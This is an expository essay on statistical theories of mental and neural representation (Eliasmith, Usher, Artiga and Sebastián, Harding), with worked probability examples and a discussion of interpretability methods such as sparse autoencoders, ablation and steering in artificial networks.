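*A New Perspective on Representational Problems* (Eliasmith, 2005) distinguishes two ways of studying how a stimulus relates to a response. From the observer's perspective, a scientist presents a known stimulus and records the neurons' response, which yields the forward probability. From the animal's perspective, the task is to infer the stimulus from the response, which requires the backward probability.

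In the DOG example, an observer who presents dogs finds a forward probability of 0.8, while an animal with only DOG to go on should put the chance of a dog at 0.4. Multiplying the first by the base rate of dogs and the second by that of DOG gives the same result, as Bayes' rule requires:

0.8 × 0.05 = 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

The result is the joint probability, which is the share of all moments in which a dog is present and DOG occurs. A full table of joint probabilities completely describes the statistical relation between the two, including both conditional probabilities.

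Eliasmith argues that neuroscientists and philosophers have relied too heavily on the observer's perspective. Since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to bars at particular angles, the usual method has been to present stimuli and see which cells fire. This makes it easy to read the experimenter's knowledge into the cell. Suppose a monkey sees a face turned 45 degrees from the centre and a face-selective cell fires more. The experimenter, who chose the picture, may say that the cell represents a face at 45 degrees. But in that lighting, and with the face partly hidden, that rate of firing might occur more often with a face at 50 degrees. From the animal's perspective, the content would then be "there is a face at 50 degrees", which is slightly wrong.

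The relation can also be simpler from the animal's perspective. In recordings from a blowfly, the best estimate of motion from firing was nearly linear, while the best estimate of firing from motion was strongly nonlinear.

Dretske had also used the backward probability, but required it to be 1. Eliasmith objects that only an ideal observer, with complete knowledge of the channel and the stimulus, could verify that it is 1. A real animal has to rely on a rough statistical model of its surroundings, some of it innate. Eliasmith cites evidence that infants perceive objects as unified wholes at three months.

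Eliasmith acknowledges that, strictly speaking, scientists can't take the animal's perspective. They can only limit themselves to the information in the animal's signals and use their own knowledge to check the result. The choice of perspective makes less difference to reference than to content. Because mutual information is symmetrical, the candidate with the highest dependence is the same from either perspective. The perspectives differ in what the vehicle conveys about its referent.

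### Content as what a decoder recovers

To explain what a vehicle conveys, Eliasmith uses a theory of neural coding he developed with the neuroscientist Charles Anderson. Encoding is the process by which a stimulus produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Decoding recovers the stimulus from the spikes. Eliasmith argues that firing can't stand in for a stimulus if nothing about the stimulus can be recovered from it. He thinks neuroscientists often consider only encoding, so they say some neurons represent a dog because a picture of a dog makes them fire.

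Eliasmith describes an experiment on crickets by Warland and colleagues that shows how decoding works for one cell. Crickets have two appendages at the rear covered in tiny hairs that detect air currents. The researchers moved a single hair in a known way and recorded the spikes of the sensory neuron attached to it. They then estimated the movement from the spikes alone by replacing each spike with a curve of the same fixed shape and adding the curves together. The sum followed the hair's movement well, and the neuron transmitted around 300 bits per second.

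For a population of neurons, the decoder is a set of weights. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and φᵢ is its weight, the estimate of a quantity x is

x̂ = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

The best weights minimize the average squared error, (x − x̂)², over all the signals that the population represents. The decoding is linear because it only multiplies the neurons' activities by the weights and adds the results, but the encoding is usually nonlinear.

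Suppose that two neurons respond to an object's horizontal position. Neuron A fires faster the further right the object is, and neuron B fires faster the further left it is.

| Position (degrees right of the midline) | Neuron A (spikes per second) | Neuron B (spikes per second) | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 40 | −10.1 |
| −5 | 14 | 28 | −4.7 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 4.7 |
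| 10 | 40 | 10 | 10.1 |

Neither neuron's firing rate changes linearly with the object's position. The best weights are about 0.338 for A and −0.338 for B, so the decoded position is 0.338 times the difference between their rates. A weight of exactly one third would give no error at 10 degrees but a larger error at 5, whereas the best weights leave a small error at both. When the neurons fire at 28 and 14, their content is that the object is 4.7 degrees to the right, although it is actually at 5.

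The same activity can be decoded in other ways. The two rates sum to 40 when the object is at the midline, 42 when it is 5 degrees to either side and 50 when it is 10 degrees to either side. Subtracting 40 and multiplying by ten gives 0, 20 and 100, which are close to the squares of the positions. Another part of the brain could therefore use these neurons to estimate position squared. Does the population represent position, position squared or both?

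Eliasmith answers that the neural activity represents the variable from which all the other decoded variables can be calculated. In the example this is position, which can't be calculated from its square because the square doesn't distinguish left from right. If the object only ever appears on the right, each variable can be calculated from the other, so this test can't decide between them. Eliasmith then chooses the variable that belongs to a coherent and useful scientific theory, which is position, because position squared isn't a standard quantity in science.

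This is reasonable for the location of an object, but it assumes that brains divide up the world roughly as scientists do. Eliasmith defends the assumption by arguing that theories of the brain should be consistent with other theories of the world. But the theory may be taking its categories from us, which is also a worry about Usher's "kinds known by the network". Elsewhere, Eliasmith says that an advantage of the statistical approach is that researchers can discover referents instead of stipulating them, and expects some of the discoveries to be surprising. It would be surprising to find a system that relied on an unfamiliar variable, but if the statistics fitted a familiar variable equally well, this preference would select the familiar one.

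The method is also harder to apply to dogs than to positions. Position has a unit, so one can compare the decoded value with the true one. Eliasmith thinks complex properties, such as being red or being a member of one's own species, have complex units inferred from simpler ones, but he says these units are still undetermined. Until someone finds them, the theory explains in more detail what it is for neurons to ascribe 4.7 degrees to an object than what it is for them to ascribe doghood.

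### What a state refers to now

The general rule identifies what a vehicle refers to over all conditions. Eliasmith adds a second version for what it refers to on a particular occasion. This occurrent referent is the cause that has the highest statistical dependence with the vehicle under the conditions in which the vehicle is currently active.

Eliasmith's example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly that responds to horizontal motion. If an experimenter flashes a series of stationary lights in quick succession, they appear to move and H1 fires. In general, across all conditions, H1's firing depends most on horizontal velocity, but under these conditions it depends most on the flashes, so the flashes are its occurrent referent. The firing still represents them as having a velocity, because its content comes from the general dependence. Nothing is moving, so the firing misrepresents the flashes.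 Eliasmith uses this mismatch between the general and occurrent cases to explain error.

H1 responds both to real motion and to well-timed flashes, so one might object that its general referent should include both. Eliasmith replies that velocity is the better candidate because so many successful theories already use it. The same argument favoured position over position squared, and here it rules out the disjunction "velocity or well-timed flashes". The statistics alone might not rule it out if the fly lived somewhere with enough flashing lights.

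The occurrent version also relies heavily on energy transfer. Suppose that at dusk foxes trigger DOG more reliably than dogs do, and that one evening a dog triggers it. If "the conditions in which it occurs" means dusk, DOG depends most on foxes under those conditions, so the rule would appear to make a fox the referent even though no fox is present. Eliasmith can avoid this because an absent fox transfers no energy to the animal. The only candidates are things actually affecting the animal, such as the dog, the grass behind it and the light between the dog and the animal. Choosing among these statistically requires many similar occasions, because a single event has no frequencies.

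### An artificial categoriser for "two-ness"

Although the theory concerns brains, Eliasmith explains concepts with a small artificial network. It has three layers:

1. The first encodes a number x between 1 and 10, to two decimal places.
2. The second encodes the distance of x from 2, or y = |2 − x|.
3. The third produces 1 if that distance is small and −1 otherwise, so that it treats every number from about 1.80 to 2.20 as a 2.

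In Eliasmith's diagram, the last layer computes z = tanh(0.20 − y), which changes sign at the right places but reaches only about 0.2 when x is exactly 2. A steeper curve would give the outputs of 1 and −1 that the text describes.

The network categorises because it maps many inputs to the same output. The second layer does this too, since 1 and 3 are both at a distance of 1 from 2. Eliasmith uses the example to meet four requirements that Fodor set for concepts. The layers are particular things with causes and effects, they sort inputs into categories, and the network can learn new categories by changing its weights. Different networks can also share a concept. A network that accepted numbers from 1.81 to 2.20 would agree with the original in almost every case, and Eliasmith thinks people share concepts to a similar degree.

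Eliasmith doesn't test the rule for referents on this network, and the network as described has no referent, because x is just a number. Suppose a sensor measures metal rods between 1 and 10 centimetres long and feeds their lengths into the first layer. The third layer then depends perfectly on whether a rod is between 1.80 and 2.20 centimetres long. It depends just as perfectly on whether the first layer encodes a number in that range, but the exclusion clause removes this candidate. The rods pass energy to the sensor and lie outside the network's computations, so the rule works here much as it does for an animal.

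It is less clear whether Eliasmith would endorse this use. The dissertation defines the system as the nervous system, but also mentions a possible theory that covers more than brains. Eliasmith's 2005 chapter describes the four-part schema as general, then narrows the system to the complete nervous system. This looks like a choice of topic, and none of the three constraints requires living cells. However, the exclusion clause refers to neurons when explaining what a computational description is, so anyone who applies the rule to another kind of system has to supply an equivalent description.

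Later work develops the account of vehicles and content more than the rule for referents. In *Neurocomputational models*, a chapter for a handbook of philosophy and neuroscience, Eliasmith refers readers to the earlier theory for its semantics. The chapter's main example is a model of how rats track their location. A peak of activity in a population of neurons represents the rat's location because it is correlated with that location and the rat uses it to find its way back to its starting point. The width of the peak can represent how uncertain the rat's estimate is. On this account, both encoding and decoding contribute to content, but Eliasmith says a full theory of representation needs more work.

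Eliasmith's 2013 book, *How to Build a Brain*, introduces semantic pointers, which are compact neural representations that carry part of a larger content and can combine into complex structures. The draft chapter *Biological Cognition* presents them as making higher-level cognition possible. Nengo's *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture*, a guide to software for building such models, compares them to pointers in computer science, which give access to information stored elsewhere. Unlike those pointers, semantic pointers also carry some meaning themselves, through their distances from one another in a vector space. The semantic pointer hypothesis concerns how representations relate to each other and combine. It is compatible with the rule that a representation refers to the external cause it depends on most, but doesn't require it.

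### Two measures of dependence

Anyone applying the hypothesis also has to choose between the pointwise and average measures, since "mutual information" can mean either. Eliasmith's dissertation and the 2005 article on the two perspectives define both. An appendix to the dissertation applies the pointwise ratio, without the logarithm, to the example of a bird with a state for cats. It shows that the state depends more on cats than on everything else exactly when cats are more likely to trigger it, which is Usher's condition 1 with two candidates. The 2005 chapter describes dependence as a relation between two measurable quantities with a joint distribution, which fits the average measure better.

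The measures can disagree, as an invented extension of the DOG example shows. Suppose a fifth of the dogs stand in good light and always trigger DOG. The other dogs trigger it with probability 0.75, so the overall probability for dogs is still 0.8. To calculate the average measure for a class, we treat whether a member of the class is present and whether DOG occurs as two yes-or-no variables.

| Candidate | Share of moments | Forward probability of DOG | Pointwise measure | Average measure |
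|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in good light | 0.01 | 1 | 3.32 bits | 0.034 bits |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.8 | 3 bits | 0.110 bits |
| Dog or fox | 0.10 | 0.55 | 2.46 bits | 0.112 bits |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.58 bits | 0.012 bits |

"Dog in good light" scores highest on the pointwise measure, so Eliasmith's rule would face the objection about narrow classes that Ryder's argument raises for Usher's. On the average measure it falls far behind, because such dogs account for only a tenth of the occurrences of DOG, and so knowing whether one is present does little to settle whether DOG occurs. But "dog or fox" also scores slightly higher than "dog" on the average measure. Including foxes raises the share of occurrences the class accounts for from 40 to 55 per cent, which just outweighs the effect of the many foxes that don't trigger the state.

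Eliasmith's reply to the narrow class is that "dog in good light" is not a legitimate candidate. Lighting is a stimulus condition, and one can't measure under all lighting conditions how a vehicle depends on dogs in good light, because the description rules most of those conditions out. This reply works for lighting, but not for classes defined by features of the dogs themselves. If the fifth of dogs that always trigger DOG were labradors, the figures in the table would be the same, but the reply would not exclude labradors, because one can observe them in any light. The pointwise measure would then make DOG refer to labradors, even though it also responds to three quarters of other dogs.

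The average measure handles that case well, and it does even better with the categoriser. If all lengths from 1 to 10 centimetres are equally common, the class of rods between 1.80 and 2.20 centimetres has an average mutual information of 0.26 bits with the output, which is all the uncertainty in the output. The class between 1.90 and 2.10 centimetres has only 0.11 bits. The two classes tie at 4.49 bits on the pointwise measure, because every rod in either class produces an output of 1.

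A preference for disjunctions sometimes gives a sensible answer. The ANIMAL state, which responds equally to dogs and foxes, had no referent under Usher's rule. The average measure gives 0.096 bits for dogs, the same for foxes and 0.211 bits for the two together, so ANIMAL refers to dogs and foxes, as it should if it doesn't distinguish them. For DOG, which does distinguish them, the disjunction scores only 0.002 bits more than "dog". If foxes triggered DOG with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3, "dog" would score higher, with 0.114 bits to the disjunction's 0.095.

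More seriously, the average measure, like Usher's condition 2, depends on how common each class is. Suppose the response rates are as in the original example, but foxes are present 2 per cent of the time instead of 5, and neither animal is present for the extra 3 per cent. "Dog" then scores 0.116 bits and "dog or fox" 0.113, so DOG refers to dogs. When more foxes move into the area, DOG comes to refer to dogs or foxes. Requiring that all stimulus conditions be included doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't settle how often each animal should appear in them.

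## Deciding which activity counts as a representation

Usher's and Eliasmith's rules both assign a referent to a given vehicle. The examples so far have supplied the vehicle, under a name such as R or DOG. In a real brain or network, researchers have to decide which activity to treat as a single state before they can measure what that state depends on.

### Neurons and sets of neurons

Eliasmith begins with single neurons, which he calls basic vehicles. He chooses neurons rather than molecules or electrons because neurons are separate from one another in space, their spikes are separate in time, and neuroscientists have had a lot of success treating them as units. He adds that a knock on the head doesn't change what the brain represents if it doesn't change how any neuron behaves.

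Higher-order vehicles are sets of neurons. Eliasmith thinks the right sets are whichever best explain behaviour, and he leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to find them. His example is the control of the eyes. The brain sends commands for how fast an eye should move, and adding these up over time gives the direction in which the eye is pointing. Each of these velocity commands is a sum of smaller commands to the eye muscles. But the smaller commands don't explain the eye's position, because the same command can occur at many different eye positions.

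Deciding which activity counts as a representation is somewhat circular, because the decision can depend on what the activity is thought to represent. Neuroscientists agree about which cells are in the first visual area of the cortex, but some call them "edge detectors" and others "orientation filters", and both names already describe what the cells represent. Eliasmith accepts that physical theory can identify a neuron, but that only a theory of content can identify it as a vehicle of representation. The circle needn't be vicious if researchers revise their views about vehicles and contents together. However, two researchers who apply the same rule to the same brain could find different referents because they have grouped the neurons differently.

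### Units, directions and learned features

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly, but they still have to choose how to group the activations. The closest equivalent of a neuron is a single unit. Units often make poor vehicles of representation because many are active in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity.

One explanation for this is superposition, in which a network keeps track of more features of its input than it has units. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across the units. Suppose a layer has two units and has to keep track of dogs, cars and foxes. It could use three directions at equal angles to one another:

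- dog: (0.87, 0.5)
- car: (−0.87, 0.5)
- fox: (0, −1)

When several features are present, their directions add together. The next layer reads off a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. If the total is above zero, the layer responds as if the feature is present.

| What is present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Car reading | Fox reading |
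|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fox | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only when all three features are present, so superposition works well for features that rarely occur together. If we treated unit 2 as a representational vehicle and counted it as active above zero, dogs and cars would trigger it equally, so neither would meet Usher's condition 1. Each of the three directions, by contrast, has a clear strongest cause.

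In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A common way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features. If **h** is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder calculates

**z** = σ(W₁**h** + b₁), and then **ĥ** = W₂**z** + b₂.

Here **z** is a list longer than **h**, with one number for each learned feature, and σ is a function that sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction **ĥ** as close as possible to **h** while keeping only a few features active. In the example, an ideal autoencoder would have three features and turn the activations (0.87, 0.5) into (1, 0, 0), where only the "dog" feature is active.

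Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, much as a language contains both words and sentences.

### Whether learned features are stable and complete

If learned features are the network's real vehicles, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize the similarity within pairs, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched its partner's.

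Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders reduced the proportion of unshared features only slowly. With nine, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were noise or hard to interpret, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automatic test. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single autoencoder therefore misses some features that seem meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that learned features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activations, rather than a complete list of the features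 the network "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them, though most features reappeared in nearly all or almost none. The higher average doesn't show that autoencoders have improved since 2025, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and used smaller autoencoders, which Paulo and Belrose had found to agree more.

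The features that didn't reappear had different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space of activations. Two surveyors could similarly map the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. If part of a network is like this, the region may be a better vehicle than any of the directions within it. Eliasmith's theory can accommodate this, since it already treats a population of neurons as a vehicle from which one can decode several quantities. Usher's rule needs a state that either occurs or doesn't, so someone would still have to divide the region into such states.

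Researchers can also select features for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often. After some further training, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. But the further training also made some features less stable, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

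### Why the list of vehicles matters

An incomplete list of vehicles does little harm to Eliasmith's rule, which compares possible causes of one vehicle at a time. If an autoencoder misses a feature, we don't find that feature's referent, but the referents of the other features stay the same. Under Usher's condition 2, a missing state can change the results for other states, because a state refers to dogs only if no other state is a better sign of dogs.

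Suppose one autoencoder finds the DOG state from the earlier example, and a dog is present 40 per cent of the times DOG occurs. None of the autoencoder's other features has a higher percentage, so DOG meets condition 2. A second autoencoder, trained on the same network, finds a feature for which the percentage is 60, so DOG no longer meets the condition. The network has not changed, so whether DOG refers to dogs would depend on which random seeds a researcher happened to use.

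Including every possible direction wouldn't solve the problem. A layer has infinitely many directions, many of them almost identical, so a feature from an autoencoder is unlikely to be exactly the best sign of dogs. A slightly different direction might well be slightly better. Even a single direction provides more than one rival, because its activation is a number, and each choice of how high it must be for the state to "occur" defines a different state.

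Suppose the animal from the earlier example meets 50 dogs in 1,000 moments. DOG's activation is above 1 at 100 of these moments, and a dog is present at 40 of those. It is above 3 at ten moments, and a dog is present at nine of those. The backward probability is therefore 0.4 for the lower threshold and 0.9 for the higher one. If both count as states, condition 2 rules out the lower-threshold state, which detects 40 of the 50 dogs, in favour of the higher-threshold state, which detects nine.

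Someone using Usher's rule therefore has to fix the list of rival features in advance and justify that list on grounds other than the rule itself. The list could include only features that reappear across many autoencoders, each with one threshold. This would make the results repeatable, but a feature that most autoencoders miss could still be the network's best sign of dogs.

### Several referents and several vehicles

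Even with an agreed list of vehicles, a rule that picks a single best match will have trouble when a state has several referents or several states have the same referent. Artiga and Sebastián give an example of each.

The first comes from colour vision. The human eye has three types of cone cell, and each responds to the total energy it receives over a broad range of wavelengths. Different mixtures of wavelengths can therefore produce the same response, and colours that match this way are called metamers. Suppose two metamers trigger a visual state with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.80. By Usher's condition 1, the state refers only to the first, so it is an error when the second triggers it. Artiga and Sebastián think it more plausible that the state refers to both.

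In the second example, a moving object passes behind a screen, and a person follows it by sight and sound. One state in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track its path. If the path is even slightly more probable given the visual state than given the auditory state, the auditory state fails condition 2 and doesn't represent the path. Some psychologists think that representing the same thing in two senses helps infants to perceive and learn. Artiga and Sebastián object that a theory of reference shouldn't rule out such duplication by definition.

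Rupert's allowance for near ties, which came up earlier with ANIMAL, would let the state refer to both colours. Rupert applies it to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. One could relax condition 2 in the same way, so that several states could refer to the same thing.

One of Artiga and Sebastián's two answers is that a state can have two referents that trigger it with quite different probabilities, and that two states can share a referent without being equally good signs of it. Counting larger differences as ties would require us to say how large, and comparing causes was attractive mainly because it avoided an arbitrary threshold.

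Their other answer is that a tie doesn't always mean a state has two referents. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid them for this reason. Suppose each triggers the same state in a predator with a probability of 0.6. If near ties are allowed, the state refers to both bees and droneflies, so a predator that avoids a dronefly has made no mistake. But avoiding a dronefly makes sense only if the predator takes it for something dangerous. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a state has two referents or the animal regularly confuses two things.

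This is a good objection to the amendment. Artiga and Sebastián direct their argument at Eliasmith as well as Usher, but it works less well against Eliasmith. His rule doesn't compare vehicles, so the visual and auditory states can both refer to the object's path. With average mutual information, the rule can also give a state two referents, as it did with ANIMAL. The dronefly is still a problem, since the same measure would make the predator's state refer to bees and droneflies together.

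Duplication is even more common in language models than in brains. In the usual design, each layer adds its results to a running list of activations that the later layers can all read, so the same information is often available in many layers. Suppose that four successive layers each contain a state for dogs, with these backward probabilities:

| Layer | Probability of a dog, given the state |
|---|---|
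| 10 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.72 |

Under the strict version of condition 2, only the state in layer 11 refers to dogs, and a little more training could make it the state in layer 12 instead. If we count differences of up to 0.05 as ties, the states in layers 10 to 12 all refer to dogs. A third option is to compare each state only with others in its own layer, so that all four can refer to dogs. This seems the most sensible, because the layers are stages of one process rather than alternatives. But it doesn't help when two units in the same layer carry the same information.

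The earlier layers are also among the candidate causes. Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition* gives the example of a brain state for red moving objects, which occurs partly because of an earlier state for motion. It argues that the later state should depend at least as strongly on the earlier one as on the objects themselves. This doesn't follow in the example, because the motion state also responds to moving things that aren't red, when the later state usually doesn't occur.

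The argument does work for two layers that carry the same information. Suppose a dog triggers the state in layer 11 with a probability of 0.9, and the state in layer 12 occurs with a probability of 0.95 if the one in layer 11 does and 0.02 if it doesn't. The probability that a dog triggers the state in layer 12 is then

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.857.

This is less than 0.95, so condition 1 favours the state in layer 11 over the dog. Eliasmith's exclusion clause rules out the layer 11 state, and Usher's rule would need a similar clause.

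### What makes a state a representation at all

So far we have assumed that the states in question represent something. Artiga and Sebastián's broadest objection is that statistical dependence can't show that they do. A theory should explain why some brain activity represents a vertical line rather than a circle, and also why it represents anything at all. Everything that has causes and effects carries information about them, yet few people think that everything is a representation.

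The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is a serious problem. If a theory gives sufficient conditions for a state to mean "dog", then any state that meets them has a meaning, and the conditions explain why. This is right, but it helps only if the conditions really are sufficient. The temperature of the chip on which a language model runs may depend more strongly on the length of the user's text than on anything else outside the computation. Eliasmith's rule would then imply that the temperature refers to the length of the text. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the rule presupposes that the state it is applied to is a representation.

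Eliasmith's example of the unused "blue" state gives a partial answer, which is that a state's meaning depends partly on its use. More precisely, its content depends on the processing before and after it, and the steps that occur most often across all stimulus conditions contribute most to its core meaning.

The answer is partial because it leaves the rule for referents unchanged. It also needs a stricter idea of use than having effects. A hot chip may turn on a fan, so the chip's temperature has effects, but the fan would respond the same way whatever had caused the heat. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* requires that a state's role depend on its content, and the temperature's role in turning on the fan does not meet that requirement.

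### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns this idea into tests for language models. Suppose a model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, the researcher needs to know what would count as the model representing a word as a noun or a verb.

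Harding divides the model into an upstream part, which turns the text into a list of activations, and a downstream part, which turns those activations into an output. The vehicle is the pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task, because a single list of activations, considered alone, carries no information about a word's type. The pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

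1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input could get the property wrong.

Harding tests for information with a probe, a small program trained to predict the property from the activations. A successful probe sets a minimum for the average mutual information between the activations and the property. For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

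This doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, we can change the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leave everything else about them the same, and see whether the model performs worse. This is hard because nobody knows exactly how the downstream part of the model extracts information from the activations. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the downstream part. She suggests, for instance, that such probes should be linear and no larger than necessary.

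It is also difficult to remove information about one property without affecting others, because the same activations carry information about many properties. In "The man with the children [verb] at us", a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave". If it uses information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should make it about equally likely to choose either verb. But if the change also damages the model's information about which noun is the subject, the result will look the same.

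Harding notes that Usher's theory also uses mutual information, but without interventions of this kind. The first criterion is close to what Usher and Eliasmith measure, but it requires only that the activations carry information about a property, not that they carry more about it than about any other. The chip's temperature does not meet the second criterion.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that has to decide whether two sameness relations both hold or both fail. One of its internal variables always matches whether two faces have the same expression, so it carries that information, and the network needs the correct value to get the right answer. In a variant of the network, the variable treats two different inputs as the same and the output is wrong. This can naturally be described as a misrepresentation and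 used to explain the wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* makes two objections to Harding's account. First, on that account a state represents something only relative to a task, so researchers can't say in general what it represents. The statistical rules have a similar difficulty, since their probabilities depend on which stimuli one includes. Second, the paper argues that the criterion of misrepresentation is unnecessary, because representing something correctly or incorrectly doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Even if that is right, Usher and Eliasmith can't treat misrepresentation as optional, because they developed their theories largely to allow for error.

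### Selective units and important units

The simplest test of use is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a network and see how much worse it performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to find out whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are also the most important. They measured selectivity as

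(highest average activity for any class − average activity for the other classes) / (the sum of the two).

This measure has the same form as the index Freedman and colleagues used for neurons in monkeys. A unit with an average activity of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else would score 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then fixed each unit's activity at zero and measured the effect on the network's errors.

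Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. The researchers repeated their analyses with mutual information instead of selectivity and found broadly similar results. The mutual information results are especially relevant to the statistical theories because they suggest that a unit's activity can depend strongly on a class without the unit being very important to the network.

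The superposition example shows one way this can happen. Unit 2 is most active for dogs and cars, but if we fix it at zero, the layer still recognises a dog or a car on its own and no longer recognises foxes.

Redundancy is another explanation. Suppose that two units each have an activation of 1 when a dog is present, and the next layer outputs "dog" if their sum is above 0.5. Removing either unit doesn't change the output, but removing both stops the layer from ever outputting "dog". Testing one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither is used. Duplication also caused a problem in the visual and auditory example, where it made a state lose its referent under condition 2 rather than hiding the state's use.

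Later work suggests that redundancy affected the results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites experiments that reproduced Morcos and colleagues' result when units were removed one at a time, but suggested that selectivity was useful when many were removed together. It also cites a study in which removing units that responded to lines at particular angles did more damage than removing less selective units. So whether selectivity is useful may depend on what a unit is selective for.

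Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising selectivity during training. They found that networks with less selectivity were more robust to naturally corrupted images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that increasing selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool them. Its own experiments suggest that selective units matter for learning early in training. A unit could therefore have helped a network learn to recognise dogs but do little in the finished network.

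Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation among learned features. The unstable features tended to respond to narrow patterns in the text, such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. The researchers then removed features and measured how well the language model predicted the next word. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened the model's predictions much more.

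A feature that responds to a single word fragment can have very high pointwise mutual information with that fragment. Under the rules, the feature would then have an unusually clear referent, even though removing it has little effect on the model's behavior.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, whereas ablation removes it. Researchers then check whether the network behaves as if the feature were present. In the "waltzes" example, they could push the activations towards "noun" and see whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, that supports the explanation that the model had treated the word as a verb.

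Steering can also mislead, as in the layer with two units. When a fox is present, the activations are (0, −1). Adding the dog direction once gives (0.87, −0.5), and the next layer's dog and fox readings are both 0.5. Adding it twice gives about (1.73, 0), which raises the dog reading to 1.5 and lowers the fox reading to 0. The network now behaves as if the fox had gone, although only the dog direction was added. A researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that the direction means "dog and no fox". To avoid this, researchers can try several strengths and check that the activations stay within the range that real inputs produce.

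## Choosing the stimuli and measuring the dependence

Once researchers have chosen a vehicle, they can measure how strongly it depends on each candidate cause. Eliasmith's rule requires them to do this under "all stimulus conditions", and Usher's covers anything that could cause the state, including things that have never caused it. No experiment can include every such case, so researchers must choose a sample of stimuli and decide how often each kind should appear.

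### What counts as a stimulus condition

Eliasmith defines stimulus conditions in two ways. Under the first definition, the conditions change whenever any physical variable relating the referent to the vehicle changes, such as distance, lighting or relative speed. A dog ten metres away at noon is therefore under different conditions from the same dog fifty metres away at dusk.

This definition makes it hard to separate small changes in the conditions from small changes in the thing itself. If we show a series of animals that changes gradually from dog to cat, at some point we are no longer showing a dog under new conditions, but the definition doesn't locate that point. Eliasmith replies that nobody can make such "dogcats" in the real world, and that an animal develops its concepts under the same limitation. But Freedman and colleagues made them in pictures by blending cats with dogs. Eliasmith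 also suggests a biological criterion, under which a change counts as a change of conditions only if it leaves the animal's own physical properties unchanged.

The second definition leaves the matter to the sciences that already use the term, such as psychophysics and neuroscience. Eliasmith admits that this may look like avoiding the question, but points out that experimenters have measured the relevant dependencies in blowflies and crickets without a general definition. His 2005 chapter discusses only the first definition.

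Both definitions cover what can vary, but not how often each variation should occur. In discussing experimental method, Eliasmith points out that an experimenter who shows a neuron one stimulus over and over gives that stimulus a probability of 1, which reflects the experiment rather than the neuron's usual surroundings. A good selection of stimuli would match the frequencies found in nature, which the experimenter has to guess. Eliasmith treats these frequencies as facts about the world, so showing a retina only dogs would not make its cells represent dogs.

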